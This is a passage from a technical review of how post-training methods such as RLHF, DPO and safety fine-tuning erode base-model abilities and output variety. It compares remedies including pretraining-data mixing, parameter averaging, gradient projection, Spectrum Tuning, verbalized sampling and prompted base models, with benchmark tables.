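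Adding pretraining text reduced the performance losses on all of these benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 still did better on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the model's responses about as much as those of a model trained without the added text.

In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value and used GPT-3 as the reference model. The SQuAD and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Setting the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ to 20 or more did restore the scores. Unlike the KL penalty, the pretraining term directly trains the model to predict ordinary text.

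The pretraining text also affected how strongly the model concentrated its probability. Two of the benchmarks present pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a name or pronoun. Ouyang and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choice, which can be at most 1 here. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark and prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
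|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, told to be respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, told to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

The pretraining text brought the entropy back to GPT-3's level when the prompt had no instruction, but with an instruction the entropy recovered only partly on Winogender and not at all on CrowS-Pairs. The pretraining text may therefore have preserved the model's behaviour mainly on inputs that look like ordinary documents.

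Adding pretraining text to RLHF training also lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The largest RLHF model gave true answers 71.2% of the time with pretraining text and 75.5% without it. When the prompt also told the model to answer only if it was certain, the figures were 61.0% and 94.4%. Web text contains many misconceptions, so training a model to keep predicting it may also preserve some of its errors.

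Mixing pretraining text into RLHF prevents the loss of base-model abilities because the model continues to be trained on next-token prediction. When this method preserves an ability, the result doesn't show whether the ability would have survived RLHF without the added text.

### Averaging the parameters before and after RLHF

Averaging works on a model that has already been through RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied it to OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction-tuning the model and training it on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In their main experiments, they repeatedly generated 32 responses to each prompt, used a reward model to select the best, and trained the model on those. They also tested DPO and proximal policy optimisation.

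As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The baseline is the instruction-tuned model, so these losses come from the preference stage. Kirk and colleagues found better results for RLHF, but they tested tasks closer to an assistant's work, so the two findings are compatible.

If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before RLHF and $\theta$ for those after it, the averaged model has the parameters

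$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A simplified case shows why a compromise might work well. Suppose that the loss on old tasks grows with the square of the distance from $\theta_0$, and the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the distance from $\theta$. A model halfway between the two then has only a quarter of the full loss on old tasks and a quarter of the full shortfall in reward.

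Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the features a network uses to solve a task. If the models before and after RLHF rely on partly different features, the averaged model can use both sets, and both are less likely to fail at once. In their simplified theory, averaging helps most when the tasks are similar and the features don't overlap, and doesn't help when the features are identical. They argue that tasks have the most in common in a network's early layers, which handle basic properties of words. In line with this, averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers improved both reward and benchmark scores.

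Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than almost every alternative tested, including early stopping, LoRA and a KL penalty. It also beat replaying pretraining text during RLHF on translation and common sense, but not on reading comprehension. The replayed text was up to four times the size of the RLHF data but still a tiny sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining set, so it may have contained little text relevant to some abilities.

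A refined version uses separate values of $\alpha$ for the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, it raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on everyday requests also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alignment tax remained.

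Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF recovers abilities by partly restoring the earlier parameters. The averaged model could therefore regain an ability even if RLHF had erased it completely.

### Projecting the gradient

A method from February 2026 tries to avoid the damage at each training step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, start with small sets of reference examples, each representing a general ability such as truthfulness. For each set, they compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that loss fastest. They then remove from the safety gradient any part that lies along these directions:

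$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-\sum_{j}\langle g_{\text{safe}},u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

The vectors $u_j$ are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and span the same space as the reference gradients. The angle brackets stand for the dot product.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (−3, 4) and the only reference gradient is (2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step changes the parameters by (0.03, −0.04). This lowers the safety loss by about 0.25 but raises the reference loss by about 0.06. Projection removes the first component of the safety gradient, leaving (0, 4). The step then lowers the safety loss by about 0.16 and leaves the reference loss unchanged. These figures are first-order approximations that hold only for small steps, so errors can build up over a long run.

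Projection also removes changes that would have lowered the reference loss. If the safety gradient were (3, 4), an ordinary step would lower both losses, but the projected step would again leave the reference loss unchanged.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. For comparison, they tried averaging the parameters and mixing in 10,000 general training examples. The table gives Qwen's scores after SFT followed by DPO. StrongREJECT tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately misleading text.

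| Benchmark | Before | Safety training only | With averaging | With general data | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 72.4 |

Projection kept the full safety improvement and nearly all of the model's ability to follow precise instructions, which IFEval measures, but it lowered the MMLU score more than safety training alone did. The results for Llama were more mixed. Safety training lowered its IFEval score from 67.3 to 43.3. The score was 57.7 with projection and 62.1 with averaging, but averaging lost more of the safety improvement than projection did.

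The paper's headline figure is an "average gain" of 42.7% for Qwen with projection, compared with 34.0% without it. Both numbers match the mean of the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, which weights benchmarks with low starting scores heavily. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point difference, although accuracy there differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual benchmarks. The IFEval result is much stronger evidence for the method than the average.

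Projection only protects abilities that the reference examples represent. In DPO runs on Qwen, the model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA when the reference set contained only helpfulness examples and 3.2% when it contained only truthfulness examples. Developers who leave out short stories or game records have no particular reason to expect the method to preserve the skills those examples represent. Usually, 100 to 200 examples per ability are enough. One SFT run took just under three hours with projection, compared with about two hours for ordinary training and four with general data mixed in.

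Like pretraining text, projection prevents a loss, so it can't show what would have happened to the ability without it. The fall in SimpleQA scores could even be a change in behaviour, since a model that has learned to decline more questions will score lower even if it still knows the answers. The experiments also started with chat models and used SFT and DPO, so it is unknown how well projection would protect a base model during full RLHF.

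### Training on whole distributions

These experiments give little information about variety, which developers can protect in other ways. According to *PRISM* (2026), recent reinforcement learning methods reward rare outcomes, add a bonus for varied wording or meaning, or use measures of mismatch that penalise omissions. It also warns that adding more solutions to the training data isn't enough if training then concentrates on one of them.

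*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, chosen because they allow many possible answers. The data include one person's replies to a survey, poems in a given format and random draws from a normal distribution. A training sequence usually begins with a description of the task, followed by many examples from the same source in random order.

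The training is a form of SFT that trains the model only on the outputs, not on the descriptions or inputs. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading probability over all the plausible answers. It can use earlier outputs to predict later ones. For example, if a survey respondent has favoured higher public spending three times, the model should give similar views a higher probability in the next answer. The model trains on each sequence only once, which makes particular answers harder to memorise.

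Sorensen and colleagues first tested how well existing models learn from such examples. They compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with a limited set of answers. The instruct model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On eight ordinary knowledge and reasoning tasks, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Post-training therefore seems to harm learning from examples more when they contain new information, such as one person's tastes, than when they only indicate which familiar task to do.

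Spectrum Tuning largely avoided this harm. On new tasks from separate sources, its accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. The table shows its effect on variety, averaged over the three model families. The first row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the target exactly. The other rows give the number of different valid answers among 100 attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check.

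| Measure | Base | Instruct | Spectrum Tuning from base | Spectrum Tuning from instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Valid answers, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Valid answers, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

The base models rarely produced a valid answer when given only a description, while the instruct models usually did but repeated the same answers. Spectrum Tuning combined the base models' variety with much of the instruct models' ability to follow the description.

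The resulting models are not good general assistants. They did about as well as their base models on standard benchmarks and generally worse than the instruct versions, and they often ignored precise requirements such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the single best answer may conflict so fundamentally with covering the whole range of answers that developers will need a separate model for each.

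The last column of the table is the most relevant to whether the ability survived post-training. Starting from the instruct models, Spectrum Tuning restored almost everything they had lost, on test tasks from different sources than the training data. This would be expected if post-training had only hidden the ability. But the training used nearly 39,000 sequences and left the models better than their base versions on every measure in the table, so it must also have taught them something, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was recovery.

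### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, a prompting technique from 2025, aims to restore variety without further training. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. The model lists the jokes with a probability beside each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities.

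The book traces the lost variety to typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar text. To see how strongly RLHF could amplify this bias, suppose the reward is the response's quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for familiarity, $a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $a$ equals $\beta$, their probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%. If $a$ is four times $\beta$, the probabilities become about 92%, 7% and 1%. The proportions change because equally good responses no longer receive equal rewards.

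However, typicality bias is probably not the whole explanation. For one-token answers of equal quality, this formula only sharpens the probabilities, and sharpening alone did not explain the number bias that West and Potts found.

Asking for a list helps because it changes the most likely response. A model that nearly always tells the same joke can use it only once in a list of five different jokes, so it has to produce four others. The larger Tülu models showed a similar effect when listing random numbers.

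The probabilities in verbalized sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with prompts that simply ask for many answers. The table shows what percentage of the possible answers to a set of simple questions each model found when allowed to give up to 50 or 100.

| Prompt | Llama 8B, 50 | Llama 8B, 100 | GPT-4o, 50 | GPT-4o, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
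| Request for many answers | 88.6 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Same request, with probabilities | 89.8 | 93.8 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| System prompt, without probabilities | 72.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2 | 89.3 | 68.6 | 77.6 |

The original prompt did better than the system prompt without probabilities, but by less than 2 points for GPT-4o. A simple request for many answers did better than the original prompt in every column. Adding probabilities to that request improved Llama's result by about a point but made GPT-4o's about 5 points worse. On these questions, most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list.

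The probabilities a model writes in its answer are separate from those it uses to choose its words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are poor at stating their confidence, so a program that samples from the stated probabilities may not reproduce the base model's distribution.

Like filler tokens and conjugate prompting, verbalized sampling changes only the input, so the extra answers must come from what the model can already do. This is good evidence that post-training had hidden some of the model's variety rather than erased it. But the method recovers that variety only across the answers in a list, so a user who asks for a single story will probably still get a typical one, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper.

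### Using a base model as an assistant

Developers can also avoid the losses by skipping post-training and putting worked examples in a base model's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 as a baseline for InstructGPT. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3's responses the highest reward-model score.

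Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the opening text. With that text, GPT-3 did about as well as versions of it fine-tuned on roughly a million examples from public collections of language tasks. SFT on demonstrations of what users wanted worked better than either method, and RLHF improved the responses further.

Sorensen and colleagues applied the same idea to a newer model, the base version of Gemma 3 12B. Their prompt described a helpful AI assistant and gave four examples of requests with good responses. They tested the model on two sets of 100 open-ended requests. Four annotators judged each response, which counted as valid if at least three accepted it. More than 40% of the base model's responses were valid. The instruct model had a higher share, but the base model's responses were so much more varied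 that it produced a larger number of distinct valid responses overall.

Four examples are too few to teach a model to answer unrelated requests, so the base model must already have had much of this ability. Some of it may have come from instruction data in its pretraining.

A prompted base model is a poor substitute for a chat model when someone wants one dependable answer. It suits people who need many different drafts and can discard the bad ones. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest using base models to predict an individual's preferences.
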